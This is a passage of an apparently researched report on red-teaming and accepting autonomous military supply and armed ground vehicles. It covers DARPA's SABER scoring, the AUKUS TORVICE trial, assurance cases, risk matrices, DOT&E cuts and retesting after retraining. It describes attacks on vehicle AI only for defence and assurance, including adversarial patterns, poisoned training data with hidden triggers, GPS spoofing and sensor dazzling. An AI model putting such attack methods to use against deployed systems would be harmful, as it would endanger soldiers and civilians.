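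DARPA has not published the weights, so assume that each is one third. Suppose the red team slows the example vehicle from 15 to 10 km/h, which makes $P$ 0.667, and that $T$ and $C$ are both 0.5. The score is

$$\frac{3}{0.667+0.5+0.5}=1.8$$

If the red team then learns to prepare the same attack faster and more cheaply, so that $T$ and $C$ fall to 0.2, the score becomes

$$\frac{3}{0.667+0.2+0.2}=2.81$$

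This 56% rise is well above the 40% target for month nine, although the vehicle performs no worse than before. At 10 km/h, it still just meets the 60-minute limit in the example clause.

If the red team saved no time or money, it would have to slow the vehicle to about 2.9 km/h to reach the 40% target, and the journey would take three and a half hours. Someone who read only that the score had risen by 40% could not tell whether the red team had slowed the vehicle this much or made a modest saving on printing and labour.

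Other combinations give stranger results:

| Attack (illustrative, equal weights) | P | T | C | Score | Example vehicle's journey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slows the vehicle by a third | 0.667 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.80 | 60 minutes, on time |
| Same effect, faster and cheaper | 0.667 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.81 | 60 minutes, on time |
| Slows the vehicle slightly more | 0.633 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.84 | 63 minutes, late |
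| Stops the vehicle, at the maximum time and cost | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.50 | Never arrives |
| No attack | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3.00 | 40 minutes, on time |

With equal weights, the red team gets its highest score in the table by doing nothing. DARPA presumably would not count that as an attack, and different weights would change the order. With weights of 0.8 for performance and 0.1 each for time and cost, stopping the vehicle would score 5 and doing nothing 1.25. DARPA intends the score to show trade-offs between effect, time and cost, not to identify a single best attack.

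The score measures how efficiently a red team produces an effect. This suits a programme that pays companies to improve attack tools, and the time and cost figures would help a buyer estimate how often an enemy could mount each attack. The score is a poor measure of the vehicle, though. Bastian calls the formula's denominator, which is the reciprocal of the score, a proxy for operational security risk. But the denominator shrinks as the attack becomes more harmful, so if anything it measures how well the vehicle resists attack.

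Acceptance requires a measure with a threshold. The score in the table is poorly suited to this because it rises by only 2% between the first and third rows, while the vehicle goes from delivering on time to missing every deadline. The arrival rate in the example clause is suitable if testers measure it under the most damaging attack that the red team finds within the budget. An attack's cost matters in deciding whether it fits the budget, but a cheap attack that does little should not outweigh an expensive one that stops every delivery.

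Average speed is also an awkward measure for traps, because a net over a ditch does not slow the vehicle until it falls in. The solicitation does not specify how a crash affects the average, so a buyer who uses the method should count a crashed vehicle as a failed mission, regardless of its earlier speed.

### The trial in South Australia

AUKUS, the defence partnership of Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, attacked self-driving vehicles in the field well before SABER began. The trial was called Trusted Operation of Robotic Vehicles in Contested Environments (TORVICE). Savage's *AUKUS partners trial autonomous systems in Australia* gives the fullest account of the set-up. The trial ran from 4 September to 5 October 2023 at the Cultana Training Area. Britain sent two Vikings, six-wheeled vehicles that can carry up to 750 kg each, and the United States sent a Jeep and two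 Ford Raptors with driving software that the US Army had developed.

The vehicles stood in for autonomous rocket launchers and other uncrewed vehicles on long-range strike missions and related tasks, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *AUKUS Defense Scientists Test Robotic Vehicles* (2024). They carried no weapons. Australian scientists attacked them with electronic warfare, lasers aimed at their optical sensors, and interference with their positioning, navigation and timing. The Australian Department of Defence (2024) says the trial tested whether the vehicles could complete their missions and stay connected to their network.

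A buyer could copy two strengths of this design. Scientists from one country attacked the other two countries' vehicles, so the attackers had little reason to spare them. The trial also measured mission performance rather than detector accuracy.

The three governments have released almost no findings. Dstl's *AUKUS trial advances AI and autonomy collaboration* reports that the vehicles carried out many missions, such as route reconnaissance, and that the outcomes will make the systems more resilient. The American and Australian announcements quote different officials saying, in identical words, that the work helps to improve systems so that they can overcome attacks. This suggests a prepared statement more than a scientific conclusion.

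The public accounts leave out:

- the number of missions, with and without attacks;
- how many missions the vehicles completed under each kind of attack;
- the power of the jammers and lasers, and their distance from the vehicles;
- how often a person had to take over;
- whether anybody repaired a weakness and repeated the attack.

The governments probably have some of these figures. If five vehicles each made four runs a day for 20 days (an illustrative rate), they would have completed 400 runs, enough to estimate a success rate for several kinds of attack. A buyer in one of the three countries can ask its own defence scientists for the figures. For everyone else, TORVICE shows that such a trial is practical but does not support a supplier's claim that a vehicle is robust.

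An American official said that the partners had performed "rigorous red teaming" of their autonomous and AI systems. About 18 months after the trial, Bastian told bidders in a presentation that operational red-teaming of AI did not exist. They may both be right if they meant different kinds of attack. The attacks that the governments describe targeted radio links, optical sensors and navigation, and none of the announcements mentions a poisoned data set or a pattern designed to fool a learned model. SABER is meant to combine those two methods with electronic attacks.

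### Later trials

Most later exercises have tested how autonomous vehicles can help their users, with little public sign of an enemy attacking the vehicles' autonomy. In November 2025, American soldiers used RACER vehicles for long-range reconnaissance in a live exercise against other troops. DARPA's account includes a sergeant's praise for the system but does not mention attempts to deceive or jam it.

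*Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets* (Campbell and Slayton, 2026) describes a demonstration with four RACER vehicles at Fort Knox on 15 October 2026. One vehicle climbed a hill, detected a possible target and stopped. Two others moved up in support, and a simulated rocket strike followed. The enemy consisted of targets about 300 yards away. The organisers could have made this a red-team trial by letting another unit hide the targets, put out decoys and block the track up the hill.

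The AUKUS partners continued testing in 2025, when they used autonomous air, land and sea vehicles to disrupt a simulated amphibious landing, according to the Australian Department of Defence. A British experiment in March 2026 focused on drones and sharing data between the three forces. Neither description includes results for attacks on the vehicles themselves.

The European Defence Agency's 2026 trial of armed ground vehicles in Norway came somewhat closer to battlefield conditions. FFI reports that participants from nine countries spent ten days testing remotely operated and autonomous vehicles in snow and with degraded communications. A poor link is a useful test of how a vehicle responds to losing contact, but unlike a jammer's crew, it cannot adapt to what the vehicle does.

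A Ukrainian trial included more active interference. Ukrinform's *Ukraine conducts large-scale testing of ground robotic platforms* describes more than 70 ground robots from 50 teams on a 10 km course. The teams did not know the route in advance, and the organisers jammed frequencies that changed continuously. Both conditions make it harder for a supplier to prepare for the test instead of for the war, and a buyer could add them to the example vehicle's trial at little cost. Ukrinform reports that most of the robots carried their stated payload, but that result does not show whether they could keep their link under jamming.

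## Deciding whether to accept the vehicle

If the example vehicle completes 28 of 29 trial runs past camouflage nets, the acceptance authority still has to judge whether those nets resemble the enemy's, whether the red team knew as much as the enemy will, and whether the army can accept the remaining losses. The programme answers these questions in the assurance case, which the authority should read mainly to find out where those answers could be wrong.

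### Building the argument

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a claims-based method for the US Department of Defense. The method starts from the claim that a system, within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks throughout its life. The programme breaks this into smaller claims and decides what evidence each one needs and how others will review it. Assessors then test, repair and retest the system until the reviewers accept the case.

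The proposal for a single case covering the whole system is partly a response to gaps between specialists. A cyber security team and a safety board can both approve a robot that would swerve in response to a printed patch, because neither checked for that weakness. A single case makes such a gap easier to notice.

The method does not set acceptable levels of risk, and it leaves developers to write the criteria by which others judge their system. A buyer who adopts the method should therefore write those criteria first. The method is only a proposal, so no programme has to follow it.

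Other methods concentrate on the learned component. AMLAS, which University of York researchers published in 2021, sets out six stages for building an argument: scoping, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. However, Dstl warns that low-level evidence is harder to combine into a convincing case for an AI system than for a traditional one, because the link between high-level requirements and detailed behaviour is less precise.

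*Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop with six British regulatory and assurance bodies. Participants wanted an assurance case to cover fallback modes as well as normal ones, state its assumptions about the robot and its surroundings, and show that the safety system is independent of the AI. A group discussing a ground robot for railway inspection raised the problems of trespassers and theft; a military vehicle could similarly be captured.

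### An assurance case for the supply vehicle

The top claim for the example vehicle could read:

> Until the next review date, on approved routes with an operator on duty, the vehicle will deliver its load as the contract requires, without unacceptable risk to people nearby, even if the attackers in the threat model target it.

The vehicle may be used only on a mapped off-road route of up to 10 km, without a weapon, and not among civilians. The top claim is divided into six smaller ones, each stating that the vehicle meets the requirement under one threat. A full case would also need claims about ordinary safety, such as not hitting soldiers. The test plan allowed one failure in 29 runs per threat. All the results are invented.

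| Threat | Evidence (illustrative) | Doubt that could defeat the claim | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite-navigation jamming | 28 of 29 missions completed with the receiver off | The map may be out of date | Holds if the map is recent |
| Satellite-navigation spoofing | 29 of 29 completed, but in open fields the alarm came at an error of 14 m instead of 10 m | A slow drift where the lidar has nothing to match | Holds only near landmarks |
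| Objects or markings that mislead the perception model | 28 of 29 completed | The red team never studied the vehicle's model | Fails |
| Dazzling or false returns to cameras and lidar | 29 of 29 completed; a light sensor confirmed that the laser hit | The enemy may attack from an angle that nobody tested | Holds for the tested angles |
| Intrusion through the radio link or onboard network | 28 of 29 completed with a hostile component on the network | The enemy may capture a controller with valid keys | Holds if units can cancel lost keys |
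| Tampered training data or updates | 28 of 29 completed with a marker on the route; records of origin for every batch | A different kind of trigger | Holds within the stated budget |

If each test gives 80% confidence, passing all six gives 80% confidence that the vehicle meets all six arrival rates, provided the tests represent the threats properly. This is because a vehicle that falls short under even one threat has at most a one in five chance of passing that test, and therefore of passing all six. Multiplying the six confidence figures, which gives $0.8^6\approx26\%$, understates the confidence in the whole set.

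### A claim that holds

The jamming claim is that the vehicle completes at least 90% of its missions with no usable satellite signal. Testers switched the receiver off before each of the 29 missions. They used two courses, and engineers had moved earth on one of them after mapping it. The vehicle got lost once, on the altered course. One failure is within the number the test plan allows, so the result supports the claim at the agreed confidence level.

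The authority should then try to defeat the claim. The vehicle had no signal to lose, so neither a stronger jammer nor jamming informed by a captured vehicle would make a difference. The claim could fail where the ground has changed more since mapping than the test course had, so the case sets a maximum age for the map. An enemy who also attacks the lidar might stop the vehicle, but the claim covers only jamming. The authority has to accept the combined attack as a remaining risk or pay for more runs.

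### A claim that fails

The evidence about misleading objects looks just as good. The red team watched the vehicle for ten days, tried nets, cloth and paint, and chose the arrangement that caused the most trouble. Testers then used that arrangement in 29 new runs, and the vehicle reached its destination in 28 of them.

The red team never had the vehicle's computer, but the threat model assumes that the enemy will capture and study one. At the illustrative capture rate of one run in 100, a unit that makes 20 runs a day loses its first computer after five days on average. The 28 successes are valid, but only for an enemy who has watched the vehicle and not yet captured a computer. The unit may face such an enemy for little longer than a week or two.

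Another 290 runs of the same kind would only make the authority more certain of how the vehicle performs against the wrong attacker. Nobody has shown that the vehicle would fail against the right one, so the claim is unsupported but not disproved. To settle the matter, a red team needs to search again for a painted pattern, with a working vehicle on its bench. If it finds one and the vehicle then arrives on only nine of 16 runs, the claim is false and somebody has to change the vehicle.

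The supplier may object that it has met its contract, because the example clause limits the attackers' numbers, time and material but does not specify whether they have studied the model. The objection is reasonable, and the buyer will probably have to pay for the new search. The authority can still reject the claim, because the army will face the enemy described in the threat model regardless of what the contract omitted.

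The original evidence might still be valid if the supplier changed the design so that the computer erases the model when anyone opens its case or when the vehicle has had no contact with its unit for a day. The red team would have to check that the erasure works, and that patterns designed on similar public models do not fool the vehicle.

### The risk matrix in MIL-STD-882E

An assurance case shows which risks remain, and American programmes commonly rate those risks with MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's standard for system safety. It combines how bad an accident would be with how likely it is. There are four levels of severity, which also take account of environmental damage:

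- *Catastrophic*: death, permanent total disability, or a loss of at least $10 million.
- *Critical*: permanent partial disability, injuries that put at least three people in hospital, or a loss of at least $1 million.
- *Marginal*: an injury that costs at least one working day, or a loss of at least $100,000.
- *Negligible*: anything less.

The probabilities below are the standard's example values for the life of one item. The standard also has a level for eliminated hazards.

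| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent: at least 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable: 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional: 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote: 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable: less than 1 in a million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

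The risk level determines who may accept the risk. Under the department's acquisition policy, only the component acquisition executive, the most senior buying official in a military department, can accept a High risk. A programme executive officer, who oversees several programmes, can accept a Serious risk, and the programme manager can accept a Medium or Low one. A user representative must agree before anyone accepts a High or Serious risk.

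These posts are changing. The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) refers to new "Portfolio Acquisition Executives". *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that the Secretary has also ordered a separate portfolio manager for unmanned systems. A programme should check who holds the authority before it asks for a signature.

The matrix suits the supply vehicle poorly because it covers injury and damage but not missed deliveries. If the vehicle costs $80,000 and its loss hurts nobody, the severity is Negligible, and the risk is only Medium even if the enemy stops the vehicle every time. The programme manager could accept that risk without higher approval while a platoon went without ammunition. Kapusta and colleagues take their definition of risk from the standard but extend harm to include damage to "mission outcomes". A buyer who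 uses the matrix for robustness should do the same, and define severity levels for missed deliveries.

### A deliberate enemy in the matrix

Engineers usually estimate probability from past accidents or test failures. This works tolerably well for brakes and badly for an enemy, who decides how often to attack. Suppose the armed variant just meets its requirement, with one wrongful engagement in 1,000 attempts to deceive it. If it lasts 20 missions and the enemy tries on 4% of them, the probability over its life is about

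$$20\times0.04\times0.001=0.0008$$

This is Remote, so the risk is Serious and a programme executive officer can accept it. If the enemy tries on every mission instead, the probability is

$$1-0.999^{20}\approx2\%$$

This is Probable, so the risk is High and the decision goes to the component acquisition executive. The two cases differ only in a guess about the enemy, not in the vehicle, and the programme making the guess has an interest in keeping the decision at a lower level.

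The figure could also change quickly. If the enemy captured a vehicle and designed a pattern that caused a wrongful engagement three times in ten, a vehicle that encountered the pattern on all 20 missions would almost certainly fire on the wrong target at least once. Accident records from before the pattern was used would show no sign of this risk.

A safer rule is to assume that the enemy will attempt any attack within the threat model's budget, and to take the chance of success from the red team's tests. This could exaggerate the risk. If assessors treated every imaginable attack as certain, they would rate nearly every risk High, and senior officials would soon sign without reading. The budget excludes some of these attacks, and intelligence can justify a lower likelihood of attempt for those that need rare skills, such as tampering with training data. It is reasonable to assume that the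 enemy will try nets and painted cloth on every mission.

For software, MIL-STD-882E already replaces probability of failure with the software's degree of control over the hardware, because engineers cannot estimate that probability from historical data. If software can cause a death and leaves no time for anyone to intervene, engineers have to analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth. If they skip this work, the risk counts as High. A similar rule for enemy action could consider the access and effort an attack needs instead of how often attacks have happened. It should not rely on reading code, because a perception model's behaviour depends mostly on its learned parameters.

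Dstl distinguishes risk from exposure, which grows with the number of systems and how long they operate. A probability of 0.0008 per vehicle is Remote, but a fleet of 1,000 would have slightly more than an even chance of at least one wrongful engagement. The authority should see the probability for the fleet as well as for each vehicle.

### Accept, limit, send back or refuse

The authority has four options.

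| Decision | When it fits | Illustrative example |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Every claim holds for the planned use | The supply vehicle, if a red team with a captured computer still cannot stop it often enough to matter |
| Accept with limits | A claim fails only in conditions that users can avoid | The supply vehicle, on routes that enemy soldiers cannot reach |
| Send back | Evidence is missing, or the supplier can repair the fault | The supply vehicle for front-line routes, until the new search is complete |
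| Refuse | A failure would do too much harm, and no limit or repair would prevent it | The armed variant's unsupervised mode, if a painted cloth can choose its targets |

The second and third decisions can apply to the same vehicle. On a route well behind the front, enemy soldiers can neither lay a painted cloth beside the track nor recover a wrecked vehicle, so the failed claim matters much less there. The army could start using the vehicle on such routes while the red team works on the captured computer. The authority should ask whether a drone could drop a misleading object on the track, since that would weaken the case for using the vehicle there.

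*Terrain* limits make sense for the spoofing claim, because the alarm came too late only in open fields. *Mission* limits could exclude missions involving casualties or explosives, where a failed run has worse consequences. *Supervision* limits could require one operator for each vehicle, but this helps only against attacks that operators noticed in the trials, and only while the link is up.

Users must also be able to keep to the limits. A digital boundary that relies on satellite navigation stops working under spoofing, when it is most needed. A limit such as "stay near landmarks" is too vague for a tired platoon, so the approval should include a map of permitted routes. Under pressure, units will probably stretch the limits anyway. If going one kilometre past a limit would turn an acceptable risk into a disaster, the authority should send the vehicle back.

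### The legal review of the armed variant

The armed variant also needs a legal review. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) reports that the United States has reviewed weapons under the law of war since 1974, and that Department of Defense Directive 5000.01 now requires it. This review covers whether soldiers could use the weapon lawfully, whereas the senior review under Directive 3000.09 covers the department's policy. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires Britain and the other parties to review new weapons. The supply vehicle normally needs no such review because it is not a weapon.

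Legal reviewers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can direct it at a military target. An ordinary machine gun raises few problems with the first two questions. For the armed variant, the answer to the third depends partly on software. If a painted cloth can make the software classify a tractor as an army truck, the reviewers need to know how often this happens, which they can learn only from the red team.

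The legal test concerns a weapon's expected use, and deception is part of that use if the army knows that the enemy can cause the error at will. The objection that enemies have always deceived soldiers is much more convincing if deception rarely works. The reviewers could approve only the mode in which an operator decides on each target, or exclude places where civilians live. Commanders still have to judge each attack, because even an approved weapon can be used unlawfully.

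Wood and Hamilton argue that a review which starts when a weapon is ready for use comes too late. By then the developer may have built several versions on top of a fault, and repairing it means reworking them all. They propose placing legal and operational advisers inside companies to give advice on request. For the armed variant, an adviser could point out early that the gun has no way to cease fire when the link drops. Early advice is useful, but a company can choose not to ask about a result that embarrasses it, so somebody outside the company still has to check the evidence.

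### The dispute over the Pentagon's test office

The dispute over DOT&E is also about how much outside checking a weapon needs. Congress created the office in 1983, after scandals including rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam, and required it to report to both Congress and the Secretary of Defense. On 27 May 2025, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it cut to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel.

The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) justifies the cut by citing an internal review, which found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that impeded the rapid deployment of the best systems. Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025) puts the expected saving at $300 million a year. A defence official told DefenseScoop that the office had 82 civilians and 12 military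 personnel before the order.

Salaries can account for only a small part of that saving. Removing 52 civilian staff at an assumed $300,000 each would save about $16 million. Most of the rest presumably comes from contractors, because the order also ended all contractor support.

GAO counted the civilian posts before and after:

| Area of the test office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
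| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| All areas | 89 | 30 | 45 |

By January 2026 the office had regained some posts. The cyber area had nearly recovered, but the land warfare area, which would presumably oversee a ground vehicle, had only about a quarter as many posts as before. The office might therefore have enough people to question a test of the example vehicle's network but not a test with nets.

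The office also reduced the number of programmes it oversees, from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. GAO attributes this to several factors, including the lack of staff. The number of programmes per civilian post still rose from about three to almost four.

In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Warren and Representative Donald Norcross set out the critics' case (Senator Warren's office, 2026). They quote GAO's finding that the cuts raise the risk of weapons reaching soldiers with "undocumented shortfalls". Staff had to take on more programmes, sometimes in fields they did not know, and for about two months they lacked access to contractor-managed test data. GAO was also concerned that the military departments might be using faster purchasing routes to avoid operational testing. In February 2026 the testing office oversaw only 15 of about 110 programmes on one such route, which an army in a hurry could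 well use to buy ground robots.

A serious argument for accepting the vehicle sooner is that crews may die while testing continues. Suppose an army makes ten supply runs a day in crewed trucks, and each run has a 0.1% chance of killing both people on board. Six months of extra testing would mean about 1,800 more crewed runs and, on average, between three and four deaths. An unmanned vehicle might have prevented those deaths even if it often failed to arrive. Dstl also treats late use as a problem, alongside early and unsafe use.

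This argument justifies accepting a known risk early, but it is a weaker reason to cut the staff who measure the risk, unless they are causing the delay. Senator Warren's office wrote that by May 2026 the department had provided no justification for the reorganisation. Critics have shown that the cuts reduced capacity and are plausibly dangerous, but no public evidence yet links them to a particular weapon that failed in service.

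In its March 2026 report, the test office presents speed and independence as compatible. It supports merging supplier, developmental and operational tests as far as possible, and says it has kept its objectivity. Merged testing would save test runs on the example vehicle, but it could also lead to another failed claim about misleading objects, because a supplier has little reason to give a red team its model and request another month of attacks.

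Congress has tried to protect some of this work. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the department to request enough money for the office to do its duties. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes another section that requires the Secretary to give Congress a certification before eliminating certain red teams that support operational tests. A House bill for the following year, listed on the tracking site Bill Sponsor, has a section on the office's deputy directors.

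### What public test reports record about enemy action

On 30 July 2026, the test office removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports from its website. The office's director, Amy Henninger, ordered the removal because other countries could use AI to find American weaknesses in the reports, according to Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, which relays a Bloomberg story. At the end of August, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported that members of Congress were demanding an explanation.

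The security concern is plausible, since many harmless details can reveal a weakness when combined. But the reports were unclassified and had been public for years, so foreign intelligence services presumably have copies. POGO, a US government watchdog, found the files still on the same website on 17 August and has published links to them. It argues that the removal appears to break federal law, which requires an unclassified annual report to Congress and public access to such reports.

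The Army programmes in the report for fiscal year 2025 include no unmanned ground vehicle, although these reports are an obvious place to look for a real test of a self-driving vehicle under attack. They do include several crewed vehicles, such as the Stryker, the M10 Booker and the Armored Multi-Purpose Vehicle. No public acceptance decision seems to record how well a military vehicle's driving software withstood deliberate deception.

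The nearest public example is a crewed vehicle, the Stryker Dragoon, which has eight wheels and a 30 mm cannon. In its report for fiscal year 2018, the test office recorded that adversaries had degraded some of the vehicle's capabilities in a contested cyber environment. Most of the weaknesses predated the upgrade that added the cannon. The public text did not identify the capabilities, the attackers' access or the number of attempts. An acceptance authority would need all three before using such a result to support a claim about another vehicle.

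## Testing again when the vehicle or the enemy changes

An acceptance decision covers one version of the vehicle, on the terrain and against the attackers that the tests represented. The assurance case for the example vehicle has a review date, but a change in any of these can invalidate part of the evidence well before then.

A small software change can be enough to require new tests. Suppose the supplier raises the vehicle's speed from 15 to 18 km/h. With the same brakes, the stopping distance grows from 4.2 to 5.7 m. If a ditch appears 8 m ahead, the run-time monitor has about half a second to act instead of 0.9 seconds, so tests at the old speed no longer show that it acts in time.

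The effects of retraining a perception model are harder to predict. Wood and Hamilton point out that small changes to a dataset or training process can shift a model's behaviour significantly, often in ways that engineers find hard to trace. A new lidar with a different scan pattern may be vulnerable to a laser attack that failed against the old one. New terrain can invalidate the spoofing claim, which held only near landmarks. An enemy who captures a computer, or thinks of laying white sheets over ditches in snow, can invalidate the evidence without any change to the vehicle.

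### When the rules require new approval or new tests

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires a modified autonomous weapon to go through both senior reviews again if it changes so substantially that it falls outside what the senior officials approved. The change can be in its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or "expected adversarial countermeasures".

The directive does not define "substantially", but it makes the approved version the point of comparison, not the latest update. A supplier therefore cannot avoid a review by splitting a large change into small ones.

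However, the rule covers only modified versions and variants. If the enemy introduces a new decoy and nobody alters the weapon, the rule probably does not apply, even though officials approved the weapon with a different enemy in mind. Another clause requires the military department to monitor for changes in design or environment that call for more testing. The new decoy should therefore lead to new tests, though not necessarily to a new approval.

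If the whole armed variant is exempt from the senior review, for example because it has no autonomous mode, it has no senior approval to renew. An update that adds an autonomous mode can end the exemption. Changes to an exempt weapon still need testing. After initial operational testing, programmes must check that further changes have not degraded critical safety features, using automated tools whenever feasible. A new operating state, such as "link lost, gun locked", may need its own tests, and a change in how the weapon moves between states may require a new operational test of the whole system. The Deputy Secretary's waiver for urgent need removes the requirement for senior review but not these testing duties. Modifications also need a legal review, as the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* explains.

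For the supply vehicle, the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires the programme manager to set criteria that will trigger new tests after fielding. The test strategy must include a monitoring plan and list the measures that testers must re-evaluate as sensors, data or threats change. The manual leaves the criteria to the programme, so a vague one would comply. A more useful criterion, with illustrative figures, would be "new tests start within a week if two vehicles fail in the same unexplained way".

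Under the manual, test organisations also support ways to return to an earlier version if a new one performs badly. The manual does not oblige the supplier to keep the earlier version available, so the buyer should require this in the contract. The vehicle should normally reject outdated files, because an enemy could otherwise reinstall a version with a known weakness. To allow an authorised return, the vehicle could store the last accepted version and go back to it only on a newly signed command that names that version.

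### Whether the 2026 update changed the trigger

From what is public, the trigger for renewed approval appears unchanged. The White House memorandum that ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 does not mention it, and the department does not seem to have published a revised directive. Wood and Hamilton still linked to the January 2023 text on 23 September, 20 days after the deadline.

The memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system on which American forces depend without the government's knowledge and approval. This rule also covers unarmed vehicles, so the contract for the example vehicle should forbid the supplier from sending a new perception model to the fleet without the buyer's consent. The memorandum also ordered standard methods for testing AI, including while it is in service, by 3 October. Some of these methods may remain classified.

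### A procedure for selective retesting

Repeating every test after every change would be safe but slow. A programme can repeat fewer tests if it knows which evidence each change affects:

1. *Record dependencies.* For each test result, list the exact model file, software versions, sensors, maps, terrain and attacks behind it.
2. *Classify the change.* Note whether it affects the operator's display, one component, a connection between components, a sensor, the terrain or the enemy. If nobody can say what a change affects, treat it as affecting everything.
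3. *Rerun the affected tests.* Start with the automated ones, which can reject a bad update overnight, and send only the survivors to the test range.
4. *Add every attack from the field to the test set.* The supplier needs examples for retraining and the testers need examples that the supplier has not seen, so divide the photographs by location.
5. *Limit use until the results are in.* Keep the old version, avoid the affected routes or have an operator drive the dangerous stretches.

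The design of the software affects how much testing must be repeated after a change. One method in the Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems is to isolate critical code from noncritical code. If the run-time monitor shares neither code nor sensors with the perception model, most of the evidence for the monitor remains valid after the model is retrained.

### A retrained perception model

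Suppose the enemy starts laying white sheets over ditches in snow. The supplier adds 3,000 photographs of snow and sheets to the training data and retrains the perception model. The model's structure, inputs and outputs stay the same, as do the planner, the localisation software and the monitor. The original tests took 29 missions for each of six threats and 32 undisturbed missions, or 206 in total. The figures are illustrative.

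| Test | Repeat? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stored images, including all recorded attacks | Yes, all of them | Retraining can change any of the model's answers |
| Timing on the vehicle's own computer | Yes | The answers still have to arrive in time |
| Undisturbed missions | Yes, all 32 | The model may now mistake snowdrifts for sheets and stop too often |
| Misleading objects | Yes: a new red-team search, then 29 missions | The disguise that worked best on the old model may not be the best one now |
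| Dazzling and false returns | Yes, 29 missions, but not the measurements of the sensors | The model may label a glaring image differently, but a laser affects the sensors as before |
| Satellite-navigation jamming and spoofing | Four check missions each | Localisation does not use the model's labels |
| Intrusion | Only a check that the vehicle rejects an altered copy of the new file | The network and its commands have not changed |
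| Tampered training data | Records of origin and screening for the new images; bench tests with newly poisoned copies | The new photographs give the enemy another way in |
| Run-time monitor | No | It has its own sensor and computer |

This plan takes 98 missions. At four a day, it needs 25 days instead of 52, plus the time for the red team's search.

The original jamming missions tested whether the vehicle could both locate itself without satellites and drive the route. The 32 undisturbed missions test the driving again, so the testers need only a few runs with the receiver off to look for large errors. Four runs cannot replace the original 29, because a vehicle that arrives only 60% of the time would still complete all four about 13% of the time. The testers can rely on the old result only because nothing that affects localisation has changed.

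That assumption could be wrong. Some localisation software might use the perception model's labels to remove plants, which move and grow, from lidar scans before matching them to the map. Retraining could then shift the vehicle's calculated position, and the testers would have to repeat the jamming and spoofing missions in full, increasing the plan to 148 missions, or 37 days. An engineer who checked only the wiring diagram could easily miss this connection, so the supplier should list every program that uses the model's output.

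If the retrained model fails against an older disguise, the buyer has to decide whether to accept the loss. A model that handles white sheets but no longer recognises green nets may still be the better choice in winter, and the approval could then apply only while there is snow on the ground.

### Monitoring after fielding

Monitoring has to detect unannounced changes. The manual calls for timely detection of data drift, which happens when the data a model receives gradually stops resembling the data it was tested on. Warning signs include increases in operator takeovers, interventions by the run-time monitor, and ground that the perception model labels as unknown.

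Operator takeovers counted across the whole fleet can reveal a change earlier than those from any single vehicle. Suppose 20 vehicles each make one run a day and operators take over once per run on average. If the takeovers are independent, the daily total will vary around 20 with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{20}\approx4.5$. A total of 34 or more, which is over three standard deviations above the average, would be a good reason to investigate. The total would not show whether the enemy or the weather caused the increase, but either could make the earlier evidence unreliable.

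A daily total like this will miss a rare attack. If the enemy uses a new disguise on 4% of runs and the disguise causes a takeover every time, the total rises by less than one. Somebody therefore also has to review every unexplained stop or loss of a vehicle. The most successful attacks leave the least data, because the vehicle may not come back. The example vehicle could send a few low-resolution images and its last planned path by radio whenever the monitor intervenes, though this would not work under jamming.

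### The cost of delay and the risk of an untested update

The enemy may switch to another disguise during the 25 days that the testers need. Wood and Hamilton warn that testing a model can take longer than developing the next version. If the supplier delivers a new model every two weeks and the buyer tests each one in full before release, the backlog of untested models will grow. The buyer should agree on a release schedule that the testers can keep up with, and allow emergency updates only for limited use.

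A simple calculation helps with an emergency update. Suppose white sheets cover ditches on 10% of the fleet's 20 daily runs. The old model fails at half of them, which costs one delivery a day. A sound new model fails at one in ten, which costs 0.2. Waiting 25 days therefore costs 20 deliveries. But if the update has a serious fault, it makes a further 30% of all runs fail, or six a day, until the unit notices and goes back to the old version after $r$ days. Let $q$ be the chance of such a fault. Releasing the update at once is better if

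$$20(1-q)>6rq$$

If the unit needs two days to notice a problem and roll back the update, an early release is better as long as $q$ is below 62.5%. If it needs 20 days, $q$ has to be below about 14%. Good monitoring and fast rollback therefore make an early release much easier to justify.

The buyer can reduce the risk further by running the automated and bench tests first, then installing the update on three of the 20 vehicles. A fault that makes 30% of runs fail would then prevent about one delivery a day, and has a 96% chance of causing at least one failure in the first nine runs. A fault that makes 1% of runs fail has only a 9% chance of appearing in those runs, so the range tests have to continue.

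This calculation does not cover a hidden trigger in the new training data. The enemy could leave the trigger unused until the whole fleet had the update, so the first three vehicles would show nothing wrong. The supplier therefore has to check where the new photographs came from before even a limited release.

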